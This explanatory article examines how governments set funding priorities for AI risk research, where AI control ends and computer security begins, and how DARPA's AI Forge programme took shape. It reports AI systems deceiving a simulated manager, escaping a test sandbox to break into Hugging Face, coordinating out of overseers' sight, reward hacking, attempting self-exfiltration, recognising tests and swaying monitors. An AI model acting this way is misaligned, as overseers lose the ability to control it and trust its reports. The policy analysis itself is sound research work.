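# How public funding priorities for AI risk research are set, and how they drift toward adjacent fields

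## AI risk research and who pays for it

AI risk research is work to understand or reduce any kind of harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It covers chatbots that give dangerous medical advice, models that could help someone build a biological weapon, and software agents that evade human supervision. AI companies, philanthropies, governments and universities all pay for it. Governments do so through budgets, agency programmes and calls for proposals, and at each of these steps somebody decides what the money is for or leaves that open.

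The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence with advice from over 30 countries and international bodies. It describes a typical study in which researchers gave language models extra training to make them sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models.

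### The problems and their names

The control problem is how to ensure that a capable AI system does what those responsible for it intend, and that they can correct it, when the system itself may be the source of danger. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment that illustrates the problem. Researchers had GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, act as a stock trader who had to make money within the law. Without any outside tampering, the model traded on an insider tip it had received and then gave its simulated manager a false reason for the trade.

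Alignment research would try to build a trader that does not attempt such a trade. AI control is a narrower programme that tries to prevent harm even if the trader does attempt it. For example, a weaker model that engineers have reason to trust could read every order before it goes out and flag the odd ones to a person. In the version that Delaney and colleagues describe, the weaker model screens computer code for backdoors. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's body for testing and studying advanced AI, funds work on both aims through a grant scheme. Its topic list, *Our priority research areas*, begins by requiring applicants to work either on preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions "even when they may attempt" them, or on designing systems that do not attempt them.

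Control research is a convenient name for the two together, though usage varies. AISI calls the whole field alignment research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which more than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped draw up, uses "control" for monitoring a finished system and stepping in where needed.

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues*, an analysis of US research grants, gives the example of a project that works out which features of a résumé make a ranking program score it higher. The same skill could help engineers notice that a model is deceiving them or help an employer explain a rejection, so it isn't possible to tell which problem a project addresses from the word "interpretability" alone.

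Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep working correctly when someone crafts its inputs to make it fail. Bengio and colleagues report that a chatbot may refuse a harmful request but answer it when the user rewrites it in the past tense. Robustness in the wider sense also includes avoiding failures that nobody set out to cause. For example, a driverless car that has learned to stop at red octagons may drive past a stop sign of another shape.

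Computer security protects computers, networks and data from people or programs that attack them. A common attack is the phishing email, which tricks an employee into typing a password into a fake website. Phishing doesn't have to involve an AI system, and the attacker starts outside the organization, whereas the insider-trading model was already working inside the firm. Some research could belong to either computer security or control research, and specialists disagree about how to classify it.

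Trustworthy AI is the broad official label. The Federation of American Scientists summarises the definition from NIST, the US standards agency, as systems that are safe, reliable, interpretable and robust, that protect privacy, and whose makers have reduced harmful bias. Research on whether a bank's loan-scoring model unfairly gives lower scores to an ethnic group, or whether it leaks customers' data, would count as trustworthy AI research without addressing the control problem.

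### The four payers

AI companies are in the strongest position to study AI risk. They own the most capable models, some of which outsiders cannot use, and they know what went into training them and what went wrong along the way. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bengio and colleagues expect the largest training runs to pass $1 billion by 2027 if costs keep growing as they have. But a company cannot easily check itself. Delaney and colleagues point out that a developer has reason to design safety tests that its own products will pass. It may also withhold useful findings, because some safety research improves the product and a competitor could copy it.

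Philanthropies can fund work on a problem early, before it has customers or voters. When GiveWell, a US charity evaluator, surveyed the field in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), mainstream computer scientists had until that year given it little attention. Elon Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, to distribute to researchers, and two small institutes ran on about $1 million a year each. GiveWell thought a donor could fund technical work, research in law, ethics and economics, or teaching. But a donor cannot require a company to give anyone access to its models, and gifts the size of those in 2015 would not cover one frontier training run today.

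Governments can pay for work that will never earn back its cost. They also have cheaper options. *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI reliability and security, lists tax incentives, research commitments in agreements with industry, and declaring a gap an official priority so that other funders notice it. But governments act slowly, since major legislation takes years while AI systems improve from month to month. They also lack some of the necessary expertise. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo to US policymakers, observes that much of the critical expertise is now in universities, startups and AI companies rather than government laboratories. A government that wants research on the newest models therefore needs the cooperation of the firms that built them.

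Universities have some money of their own, from fees, endowments and core budgets, which can pay for a professor or doctoral student to work on a question that no sponsor has asked. Interpretability research suits them, as Delaney and colleagues note, because good work does not require the largest models and leads to publishable papers. Experiments on how to train frontier systems are mostly out of reach because universities lack the computing power. Universities also very often spend outside money. According to the Federation of American Scientists, much early AI research came from academic laboratories funded mainly by the US federal government.

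### Why markets leave some research undone

Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it does not use it up and its maker cannot easily keep others from using it. A published method for catching a model that deliberately underperforms in safety tests is close to a public good, because every developer can use it once one has paid for it. Benefits to people who did not pay are called spillovers, and they give each developer less reason to pay for the research. A developer can keep its method secret, but then its competitors' customers go without the protection.

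*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this reasoning to exploratory safety research, which has fixed, upfront costs and results that spill over to others. The paper concludes that we should "strongly suspect" an undersupply of such research and that public grants remain essential.

Another reason is harm to outsiders, which economists call an externality. When someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, the harm to the victim does not appear in the developer's accounts. Pollution is the usual comparison. Competition makes this worse, because a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not.

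How large the shortfall is, nobody has measured well. According to the previous edition of the international survey, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and the concern rested on economic principles and on evidence from other fields. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, has since worked the question through in a mathematical model. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, say travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training. Each agency then bargains with it over the fee, adds safety training of its own, and chooses how much to sell. An agency's cost per unit of output is

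c = a + b / n^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b the size of the penalty for imperfect training, n the effective amount of safety data, and β a measure of how easily the model learns. More data lowers the cost, though each further batch helps less than the one before.

The provider's spending on safety training lowers costs for all the agencies, but the provider recovers only the share of the gain it can win in fee negotiations. If it captures half, it will stop at the point where another dollar of training would bring the industry two dollars of benefit, even though the industry would profit from more. The agencies, by contrast, generally spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit, because lower costs win sales from competitors.

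So theory suggests that markets neglect upstream safety work whose benefits spread widely, but it does not support the broader claim that they neglect safety in general. Tsoy confines the model to lesser errors, such as toxic replies or unqualified legal advice, and leaves out catastrophic risks, where most of the harm would fall on people who are not party to any contract.

A market failure does not automatically call for grants. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes an alternative in which the law would require AI firms to insure themselves through a mutual company they jointly own, so that they would in effect be buying into a shared research venture. Casper and Mindermann argue that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. In those cases, developers lacked a reason to use the methods, and more research does not provide one.

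### What companies fund without being asked

Delaney and colleagues tried to find out which safety research the market provides. They collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, sorted them by approach, and assessed whether each approach would help a company's reputation, ease its dealings with regulators or make its products more useful. The table shows eight of their eleven categories.

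| Approach | Share of papers | Why a company would pay | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 39% | More helpful chatbots, fewer offensive replies | The more speculative methods pay off late |
| Mechanistic interpretability (translating a model's internals into human concepts) | 24% | Attracts talent; may lead to better models | Could hasten burdensome rules on explaining decisions |
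| Robustness | 13% | Opens markets such as surgery and driving | Can lower peak performance |
| Safety evaluations | 11% | Satisfies regulators, backs up safety claims | A failed test is bad publicity |
| Safety by design (building AI on new, provably safer foundations) | 3% | Little | Distant pay-off; early versions may be less capable |
| Model organisms (small models built to misbehave, for study) | 1% | Little | Alarming publicity, possible legal liability |
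| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0% | Agents that cooperate are more useful | Hard to say whose fault a failure was |
| AI control | 0% | Could allow use of a model that its maker does not fully trust | Implies that the model may have unwanted intentions |

The percentages are now out of date, and they leave out work the companies did not publish. DeepMind, for example, had work on interacting agents that fell outside the search. The reasons in the right-hand columns are probably less dated. Delaney and colleagues expected safety by design, model organisms and multi-agent safety to stay unattractive to companies. They allowed for exceptions, since Anthropic researchers had pioneered model organisms.

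They found no lasting obstacle to AI control research, and predicted that companies would study power-seeking behaviour once their systems began to show it. That condition seems closer to being met. By July 2026, Casper and Mindermann were describing behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical challenge to safety testing. A developer that cannot rely on its own tests has a commercial reason to pay for at least some control research, so it would be out of date to argue for public funding on the grounds that the whole field has no commercial value.

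Kraprayoon argues that companies will fix visible problems, such as a chatbot that mishandles customers or a car that crashes, because buyers complain and courts may award damages. They are less likely to pay for costly basic research into how models acquire unexpected abilities, or for the years of work needed to build defences against foreign intelligence services. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), however, describes a pattern of minimal changes even after harms come to light. Its examples include the lawsuits against Character.ai, a chatbot company, over bots that allegedly encouraged self-harm among teenagers. The two accounts are consistent if companies respond to financial cost rather than publicity, since a highly visible harm may still cost the company little.

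### From the argument to the grant

An appropriation is a legislature's legal permission for an agency to spend a certain sum of public money on a certain purpose. Legislators can also reserve money within a larger budget for a particular project or recipient, which is called an earmark. Funders invite research proposals through a solicitation, a published call that states the topics, rules and sums on offer. In merit review, experts, usually academics in the same field, grade those proposals. A programme manager is an official who designs a research programme and picks its projects, with more discretion than a review panel has.

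The public-goods argument gives a state a reason to fund AI risk research, but it does not determine which problem to fund. Keeping spies from stealing a trained model meets the economist's test for a public good about as well as studying whether the model deceives its supervisors, and Kraprayoon's memo proposes a single programme for both. Grant labels do not determine which problem gets studied either. When the Federation of American Scientists sorted its sample of grants, its single "robustness/safety" category could cover both a vision system that copes with unfamiliar images and a study of how AI systems might fail dangerously. A legislator can vote for one of these and a reviewer, in good faith, can approve the other.

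## Where control research ends and computer security begins

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute circulated an open letter supporting research to keep AI robust and beneficial, and more than 8,000 people signed it. An accompanying paper, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016; first published in *AI Magazine* in 2015), gives examples of such research and divides the technical work into verification, validity, security and control.

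Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties. Its question is "Did I build the system right?", and the result is a theorem of the form

if the environment satisfies φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies ψ

where φ is a set of assumptions about the world and ψ a set of requirements. Validity covers what such a theorem leaves open, under the question "Did I build the right system?" The assumptions may be false, or the requirements may be the wrong ones. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that has to pick up as much dirt as possible. It can meet the requirement by emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again. The designer should have asked for a clean floor.

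Security means preventing unauthorised parties from deliberately manipulating the system. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a longer companion document that the Institute wrote partly for potential grantees, phrases the question as "How can I prevent unauthorized access?" Control means keeping meaningful human control over a system once it is running: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

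Security and control are easy to separate in the near term. Russell and colleagues include intrusion detection and malware analysis under security, and the question of how a self-driving car should hand over to its driver under control. The boundary is less clear in the long-term half of the paper. They argue that building "containers" for AI systems may help if validity and control remain unsolved, and they class that work as security, together with defence against attacks from "within" a system. The companion survey also lists tripwires for detecting misbehaviour and methods for detecting an intent to deceive under security. It puts corrigibility, the property of a system that lets people switch it off or change it, under control, and teaching a system human values under validity.

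From the start, three of the four headings included some control research in the broad sense. A funder who offered money for "security" in 2015 could have received a proposal on computer viruses or on containing a deceptive machine, and either would have fitted the heading.

### How official bodies divide the field now

AISI's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* describes one team working on misuse, Safeguards Analysis, and two working on loss of control, Control and Alignment. Safeguards Analysis works against people who try to get criminal help out of a chatbot, plant malicious material in a model's training data or in the documents it reads, or strip the safeguards from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The Control team works on AI control, with measures such as AI monitors and human audits. AISI does not expect misuse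 safeguards to replace control measures, since the safeguards "are not designed to resist intentional subversion by misaligned AIs".

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It sorts research by stage instead: assessing risks, developing a system, and controlling it after deployment. Even these stages overlap. An external filter that blocks questions about biological weapons is part of development if the system includes the filter, but part of control if the system is only the language model.

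The 2026 edition kept the stages and added a fourth area, on making society more resilient. In the control chapter, though, Casper and Mindermann distinguish conventional monitoring, which often parallels techniques from cybersecurity and content moderation, from methods for systems that may actively undermine attempts to control them. The same research can therefore fall into different categories depending on whose list a funder uses.

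| Research topic | 2015 documents | AISI | 2026 Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks through an agent's inputs | Security | Misuse | Development |
| Confining a system that may misbehave | Security | Control | Development |
| Monitors on a running system | Security | Misuse and control | Control |
| Getting a system to learn what people want | Validity | Alignment | Development |

### A test

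AISI's division suggests a way to tell the fields apart without relying on labels. The first question is whether the work is meant to stop an outsider or the AI system itself. If it is meant to stop an outsider, the second question is whether the result would still help if the system were the adversary.

The second question matters because a tool built for one purpose can serve another. In the insider-trading experiment, teaching the firm's staff to recognise phishing emails would have done nothing about the model's trade. A tamper-proof log of every order might have been useful, even if the firm had bought it to catch dishonest employees.

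Here, a system counts as an "adversary" if it works against what the people responsible for it intend, even without malice. Alignment research also counts as work on the system, because it tries to stop such an adversary from arising. Failures with no adversary, such as the car that misses an oddly shaped stop sign, fall outside the test. Research on them may well deserve public money, but for different reasons.

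Abbey Chaver, who works at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving but was writing in a personal capacity, sorts security work in a similar way. One group of problems is securing AI and computing power from malicious people, and another is securing systems and computing power from rogue AI. A third, responding to AI's hacking abilities, falls on both sides of the test because it concerns what AI can do to everyone else's computers, whoever is directing it.

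### Hard cases

Adversarial robustness looks like plain computer security. According to Casper and Mindermann, a large competition in 2025 found over 60,000 successful exploits against the safeguards of 19 AI products. In such contests, people attack the model. A misaligned model can misbehave without anyone persuading it to, so training it to refuse cleverly worded requests does little to restrain it.

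Defending a model against hostile inputs becomes control research when the model is a monitor and the inputs come from the AI system it screens. For example, a trading model could word its orders to get past the weaker model that checks them. Casper and Mindermann list reliable monitoring under deliberate evasion as an open research problem. A security project and a control project may use identical mathematics, so a reviewer needs to know who or what writes the hostile inputs.

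Theft of model weights is split more evenly between the two fields. The weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, and anyone who obtains a copy can run the model without its maker's safeguards. The suspected thieves are usually foreign intelligence services and competitors, but Casper and Mindermann also report that, under specific conditions in controlled experiments, models have attempted to copy themselves out. A cap on how much data can leave a data centre should work against both threats. Vetting employees would not stop a model, and neither would keeping strangers off the network if the model's job already gives it access. Chaver thinks that much of this security work is useful against states, terrorists and rogue AI alike, which seems right for the physical and network defences. Still, weight security only stops a model from leaving, so it would not have stopped the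 trading model, which did its damage from inside the firm.

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides a command in a web page or email, and an AI agent that reads it obeys the command instead of its user. AISI classes this as a third-party attack on an "otherwise benign" system. Training the agent to ignore planted commands would not help if the agent's own aims were the problem. Restricting what the agent can do after reading an untrusted page would probably help in both cases, because the restriction does not depend on why the agent misbehaves.

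Data poisoning is harder to classify. An outsider tampers with the training data, which AISI notes can give them control over a model's goals as well as its actions. The outsider may be gone by the time the model is in use, but the danger remains in the model. Unlike a method for detecting tampered files, a method for finding planted goals could also help find goals that nobody planted, though this would have to be shown.

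Isolating agents under test applies the skills of computer security, with the system itself as the adversary. Engineers confine the agent to a closed environment, called a sandbox, so that its actions don't affect anything outside. Russell and colleagues thought that containing an arbitrary AI system might prove prohibitively difficult, and suggested that it might work better to design a system and its container in parallel, so that engineers could base the containment on the design's strengths and weaknesses. By the test, this is control research even if everyone on the project trained in computer security. Other isolation work protects a developer's intellectual property from outside auditors who need to examine its model.

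Interpretability research does not inherently involve an adversary, so whether it counts as control research depends on what the researcher wants to find out. AISI is interested in worst-case guarantees that a model's errors do not form a pattern that could subvert human intent. An explanation of why a program ranked a résumé highly need not meet that standard, because the program has no goals that would lead it to hide anything.

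A method that relies on the model's own account of its reasoning may fail when the model is the adversary. Casper and Mindermann describe experiments in which language models gave logical arguments for answers they had picked up from improper hints, such as the correct option always being "B". They add that training pressure on the written reasoning can teach a model to disguise it. Methods that look directly at a model's internals avoid that weakness, but it is still unclear how often they beat simpler techniques in practice.

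### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with certain safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a hub for open-source AI. OpenAI's technical report attributes much of the activity to a research model that the company used only internally.

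METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, describes a hack that lasted several days in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents coordinated the hack on an unsanctioned shared message board. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 notes and messages, and 700 of them took part in the attack.

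The test gives a different result for each company. For Hugging Face, the attacker was someone else's software that had entered its systems, and the company would have needed much the same defences if criminals had sent it. For OpenAI, the adversary was its own system working on a task the company had set, and OpenAI, unlike Hugging Face, could have made its models better behaved.

OpenAI (2026) divided its response along the same line. It brought in advisers including CrowdStrike, a security firm, to check its understanding of what the models had done on the networks, and asked METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to assess how the models had behaved. The technical report has one chapter of lessons for security and another for alignment. One security lesson is that human attackers may start to use groups of autonomous agents in this way, which is again a threat from outsiders. The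 alignment chapter covers reward hacking, where a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend, and persistence, which makes an agent useful but can amplify misalignment. OpenAI's planned remedies include tighter network restrictions and changes to how it trains its models.

It is uncertain whether the models had a hostile aim. The technical report calls their actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls them misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. The two descriptions are compatible, and either is enough for the incident to count as a control problem.

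A security team can stop once it has found and fixed the vulnerabilities. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of AI incidents to also ask what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training produced them. Outsiders would need to run the models themselves and analyse the training data to answer those questions. They had much less access in the Hugging Face case. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms, limited the outside inquiry to one week of a two-month episode, and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days.

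The inquiry also encountered the monitoring problem. METR used AI models to help analyse the agents' records, but its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told the paper that the agents' reasoning often swayed the analysis, which he called "very credulous". A monitor that accepts misleading claims from the system it is checking lacks robustness, and here those claims came from other AI systems.

### The model as insider

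Security specialists use the term insider threat for someone who has legitimate access, such as a bank clerk who steals from accounts. On one view, control research is a branch of computer security that treats the model as an insider threat. A bank can require two signatures on large transfers, limit what each clerk can do, and keep records without knowing whether its clerks are honest. The same measures should work on an AI agent whose intentions nobody can read.

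Chaver's list of security problems includes how to use untrusted AI labour safely and how to prevent or detect rogue deployments. Chaver argues that security problems are well defined, that capable people have already developed many of the techniques, and that the work depends less than interpretability does on how today's models are built. Security work also matters most if AI becomes dangerous before anyone has solved alignment.

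The comparison with a clerk has limits. Unlike a bank's clerks, 1,200 near-identical AI agents can all learn the same trick in an afternoon. Some models can also now recognise tests, whereas clerks find it hard to tell a real customer from an auditor posing as one. Casper and Mindermann cite an evaluation of Claude 4.6, an Anthropic model, by the testing organisation Apollo Research. The model's outputs mentioned being under evaluation so often that Apollo concluded its tests could not offer reliable evidence of alignment. AISI's control researchers also can't obtain a real saboteur model on demand, so they have to use stand-in models in simulated workplaces. These stand-ins may be easier or harder to catch than a real saboteur.

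The opposing view is that security methods do not change the system's aims. A stronger sandbox might have protected Hugging Face in July, but the model inside it would have had the same tendencies, and many of the jobs people want agents to do require internet access. AISI currently believes that control methods do not reliably scale past a certain level of AI capability, because the auditing becomes too difficult for people. Chaver lists a stronger objection to security work, that a truly superintelligent system would evade any protection, so only alignment is worth working on. Casper and Mindermann worry instead that better oversight methods could help developers build systems that people cannot monitor. They warn against "safetywashing", where safety is the stated motive for work that brings no net gain in safety.

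These views conflict less than they first appear to. The insider comparison fits AI control well and alignment hardly at all, and Chaver's list also leaves out alignment training because it relies heavily on machine-learning research rather than security techniques. The remaining dispute is mostly about timing. Funding containment achieves little if systems will soon be too capable to contain, but containment may be the only safeguard available if alignment takes decades. AISI concedes that nobody can currently guarantee that a highly capable system will act as people intend. In the July incident, containment failed with present-day models, which counts against relying on it. The incident doesn't settle the matter, though, because OpenAI had turned off some safeguards and maintains in its report that its product guardrails would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe.

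### What each view implies for a funder

A funder who treats the model as an insider threat can run control research through an existing cybersecurity programme. The reviewers will understand containment, access limits and audit, so they can judge the proposals. But the call for proposals has to name the model as the attacker, or projects on keeping intruders out will also qualify. The programme would also have to pay for things that a security laboratory may not have, such as models that behave like saboteurs and test environments that resemble a leading AI company's code and infrastructure, both of which AISI prioritises.

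A funder who thinks the system's aims are the real problem needs a separate budget for alignment, because that work does not fit naturally in a security programme. The reviewers would have to know machine learning and, for some of AISI's topics, machine learning theory. Grantees may need access to training data that only the developers hold. The results will also be harder to judge, because a hired team can attack a sandbox but cannot test a proposed theory of how to reward behaviour that people cannot evaluate in the same way.

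A funder unsure where to draw the line between control research and computer security could require in its call that proposals treat the AI system itself as an adversary. UK AISI comes close in its Alignment Project, which funds work on "safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems". The words "from misaligned AI systems" exclude research whose only adversary is a human intruder, which a call for "AI security" would admit. The stricter wording still covers both alignment and containment. A limit on data leaving a data centre could qualify without changing what the model is disposed to do, so a funder who cares about the model's dispositions has to reserve part of the money for work on them.

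## How governments choose what to fund

Whoever writes a call for proposals decides whether it names the AI system as the adversary, but works within limits set by others. One line of AI risk research in the United States shows most of this sequence of decisions, from a sentence in a White House strategy in July 2025 to a competition for university teams a year later.

### From a sentence to a programme

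*America's AI Action Plan* is a list of White House policy recommendations for federal agencies. It recommended that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's agency for high-risk research, lead a programme "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". DARPA was to work with the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic university research outside medicine, and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, then called CAISI and now CAISSI.

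The Plan justified this research by what it would allow the government to do with AI. In the passage that Insurance Journal (2025) reprinted, the Plan argued that engineers often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output, which makes the model hard to predict and therefore hard to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake. The recommendation covered both a model that works against its operators and one that mistakes a school bus for a tank, since both are unpredictable in this sense.

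Under the same heading, the Plan asked the Defense Department to arrange "AI hackathons" with other agencies, Breaking Defense reported. In these events, outsiders attack government AI systems and report the weaknesses they find. This is security testing, with people as the attackers, so control research was grouped with a neighbouring field from the beginning.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy coordinated the AI Action Plan, according to the House Science Committee (2026). MacKenzie, in *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, lists interpretability and control research among the parts of the Plan that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had proposed to the administration. This does not prove that its advice was decisive, since others could have made the same suggestion.

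The recommendation came with no money. On the day the Plan was published, Bullock (2025) wrote in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* that its value would depend on later executive orders and on what agencies did. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* reported that the head of the White House science office expected agencies to carry out the Plan's policies within six to twelve months. DARPA and NSF launched the programme, AI Forge, on 1 June 2026, just over ten months after the Plan was published. That is within the schedule if a launch counts as carrying out the policy.

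### Who chose the challenges

In January 2026 the programme held a workshop to decide what the three phrases meant, with eight frontier AI companies, chief AI officers from more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies, and other officials. DARPA's *AI Forge*, a guide for research teams, sets out the fifteen "Critical AI Challenges for National Security" the participants agreed on, five for each phrase. The guide also draws on conversations with the people who wrote the Action Plan. It does not name the companies, and it mentions no university researchers or independent testing organisations such as METR at the workshop, although universities were to do the research.

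DARPA defines AI control as "techniques for building AI systems that reliably execute human intent", which is wider than the usual meaning because it includes alignment research. The table lists the five challenges under that heading.

| Control challenge | What DARPA wants | Where the danger comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable steerability | Models that follow their operators' intent, recognise their own uncertainty, and stop to ask when the stakes are high | The system, through goals that its makers specified badly or that it learned wrongly |
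| Provenance | A checkable record of where a system's data, code and updates came from, including parts that other AI agents wrote | Errors and unnoticed changes in the supply chain |
| Secure sandboxing | Closed environments with provable limits on what an agent can do and see | The system, which designers must not assume to be trustworthy |
| Runtime control | Ways to correct, restrict or pause an agent while it is working | The system, when it departs from its operators' intent |
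| Predictive evaluation | Tests that forecast how an agent will behave in real use, including deception and rare disasters | The system, which may recognise that it is in a test |

Four of the five challenges fit control research well. The sandboxing challenge is the most explicit, since it tells applicants to assume that the agent may have goals its operators did not intend. But it also asks for sandboxes that stop an agent from accidentally mixing data of different secrecy levels, and a team could propose to work only on that, assuming a perfectly obedient agent. The provenance challenge is the weakest fit, because its suggested methods include cryptographic signatures and secure registries of software components, which a software security laboratory could offer without changing its work much.

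Some control research also falls under interpretability. One challenge there is to develop methods for reconstructing why an agent took a series of actions and for tracing an anomaly back to the training that caused it, which is close to what METR wanted from investigators after the Hugging Face break-in. Another is to find ways to check the scientific findings of AI systems that know more than human experts. Researchers on the control problem also care about supervising such systems, but the stated goal here is science that others can trust and build on.

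For adversarial robustness, DARPA wants defences against poisoned training data, attackers who repeatedly probe a system, and manipulation of groups of agents. It also wants better ways to measure robustness. The adversaries are mostly outsiders, some of whom use AI to attack faster.

One robustness challenge in DARPA's guide concerns continual learning, in which a system keeps changing as it takes in new data during use. An enemy could feed such a system misleading data for months. The guide "takes the position" that the operational benefits outweigh the risks and asks researchers to make the practice secure. This settles the policy question of whether to use continual learning before anyone has applied. A researcher who believes that the military should not field such systems at all, because nobody can be sure what they will become, would have trouble writing a competitive proposal.

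DARPA justifies public funding with a version of the public-goods argument, describing the challenges as underfunded because they bring no immediate commercial payoff. Marge (2026), the official who manages the programme, says in the talk *Frontier AI for National Security*, "The market will not solve this organically". That seems right for military certification, which has few private customers, but less clearly right for sandboxes and runtime monitors, which AI companies need for their own agents.

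DARPA promised to revise the challenges every six months. By late November 2026 the programme's website, run by the company GovSignals, showed a second list, with nine challenges under four headings. Three were under control: enforcing limits on what an agent is authorised to do, verifying that an agent remains steerable when its objectives change, and controlling AI systems that carry out research and development on their own. Autonomous research had appeared in the first list only as an application of sandboxing. Checking AI-generated science moved from interpretability to a new heading, AI assurance, while provenance and data poisoning no longer had their own challenges. Officials could make these changes without a new law, a new budget line or a new White House strategy.

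### From the call to the money

At launch, DARPA issued a notice, *AI Forge Program* (2026), asking universities what they could contribute. It offered no funding at that stage. Universities had three weeks to describe their computing facilities, past research and links with defence contractors, state whether they could handle classified work, and rank their interest in interpretability, control and robustness. DARPA accepted one response per university, approved by a senior administrator, and refused to read submissions from individual professors.

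That rule gave university administrators an early say over the research. In the University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information*, for example, the campus research office asked staff for details of relevant work so that it could write the joint response. If a research office knows its cybersecurity centre well but doesn't know that two people on campus study deceptive models, it may well describe only the centre. DARPA received nearly 130 responses.

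The respondents were to form a pool of universities that could compete for short research projects. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* sets out the procedure:

1. Riverside Research, which administers the forum, sends the call to member universities and collects their proposals.
2. The Governing Council, which DARPA leads with NSF as co-lead, picks some of them for a "Pitch Day".
3. The teams present their ideas, and the Council chooses the winners.
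4. Riverside Research negotiates a contract with each winning university.
5. The team has twelve months to do the work and demonstrates its results to the Council.

AI companies form a scientific advisory board and supply access to their models, and a separate national security board supplies problems and examples of use. GovSignals lists thirteen government sponsors, eleven of them military or intelligence bodies. The other two are NSF and CAISSI, and CAISSI probably has little influence. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that CAISSI's allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and that it had no permanent leader.

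The competition's rules further limit who can compete. Each university may submit only one proposal per cycle, on one challenge, so a university with three strong teams has to leave two out. If all 129 institutions that GovSignals listed in late August had applied in the first cycle, the fifteen challenges would have averaged fewer than nine proposals each. Only US universities and military academies may lead a project, and the lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents. Nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research could take part only as partners of a university, if at all.

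DARPA had first mentioned projects costing between $750,000 and $3 million or more. The cap in the first cycle was $1.5 million for labour and overheads, and teams were to estimate their computing needs separately. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) reports on a five-year, $7.5 million Defense Department grant to researchers at five universities who want to combine machine learning with logical reasoning. That grant also comes to $1.5 million a year, but its length matters. A team that already has a working method can extend it in twelve months, while a professor who wants to move into control research from another subject and train doctoral students in it needs closer to five years.

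GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* shows that the first competition had closed by late August 2026. The programme had no active projects at that point, and its website still showed no awards in late November. Sixteen months after the White House asked for research on AI control, the request had produced two lists of problems, a pool of universities and a competition, but no publicly announced research project.

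The US government can move faster than this. The Energy Department opened a call for projects that use AI in science in March 2026 and had announced 278 awards by 22 July, according to UW–Madison (2026). The comparison is a little unfair to AI Forge, because the Energy Department already had a network of national laboratories, while DARPA had to set up a new forum. Still, the Energy Department, whose research has an established constituency, had projects under way before AI Forge did.

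### Who can change the topic in the United States

Most federal research money goes through the same steps, and somebody can change the topic at each of them.

| Step | Who decides | How the topic can change |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | The White House, with advice from agencies | It can name a subject, often without attaching money |
| President's request | Agencies and the White House budget office | They can enlarge, cut or omit a programme |
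| Appropriation | Congress | It can reject the request, earmark money or add instructions |
| Solicitation | Agency staff | They turn a phrase into topics, eligibility rules and project sizes |
| Review | Outside experts, agency staff or both | They decide which interpretations of a topic count as good research |
| Award | Agency officials | They can balance the portfolio, renegotiate a project's scope or decline to fund it |

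One strategy can also replace another. The Action Plan announced a National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which could rank the same subjects differently. *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Strategic Plan as forthcoming.

Congress also passes laws that authorise spending without providing the money, though people often confuse the two. The CHIPS and Science Act authorised about $15.6 billion for NSF in 2024, but Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion. A control research programme authorised in this way would have no money until the appropriations committees funded it.

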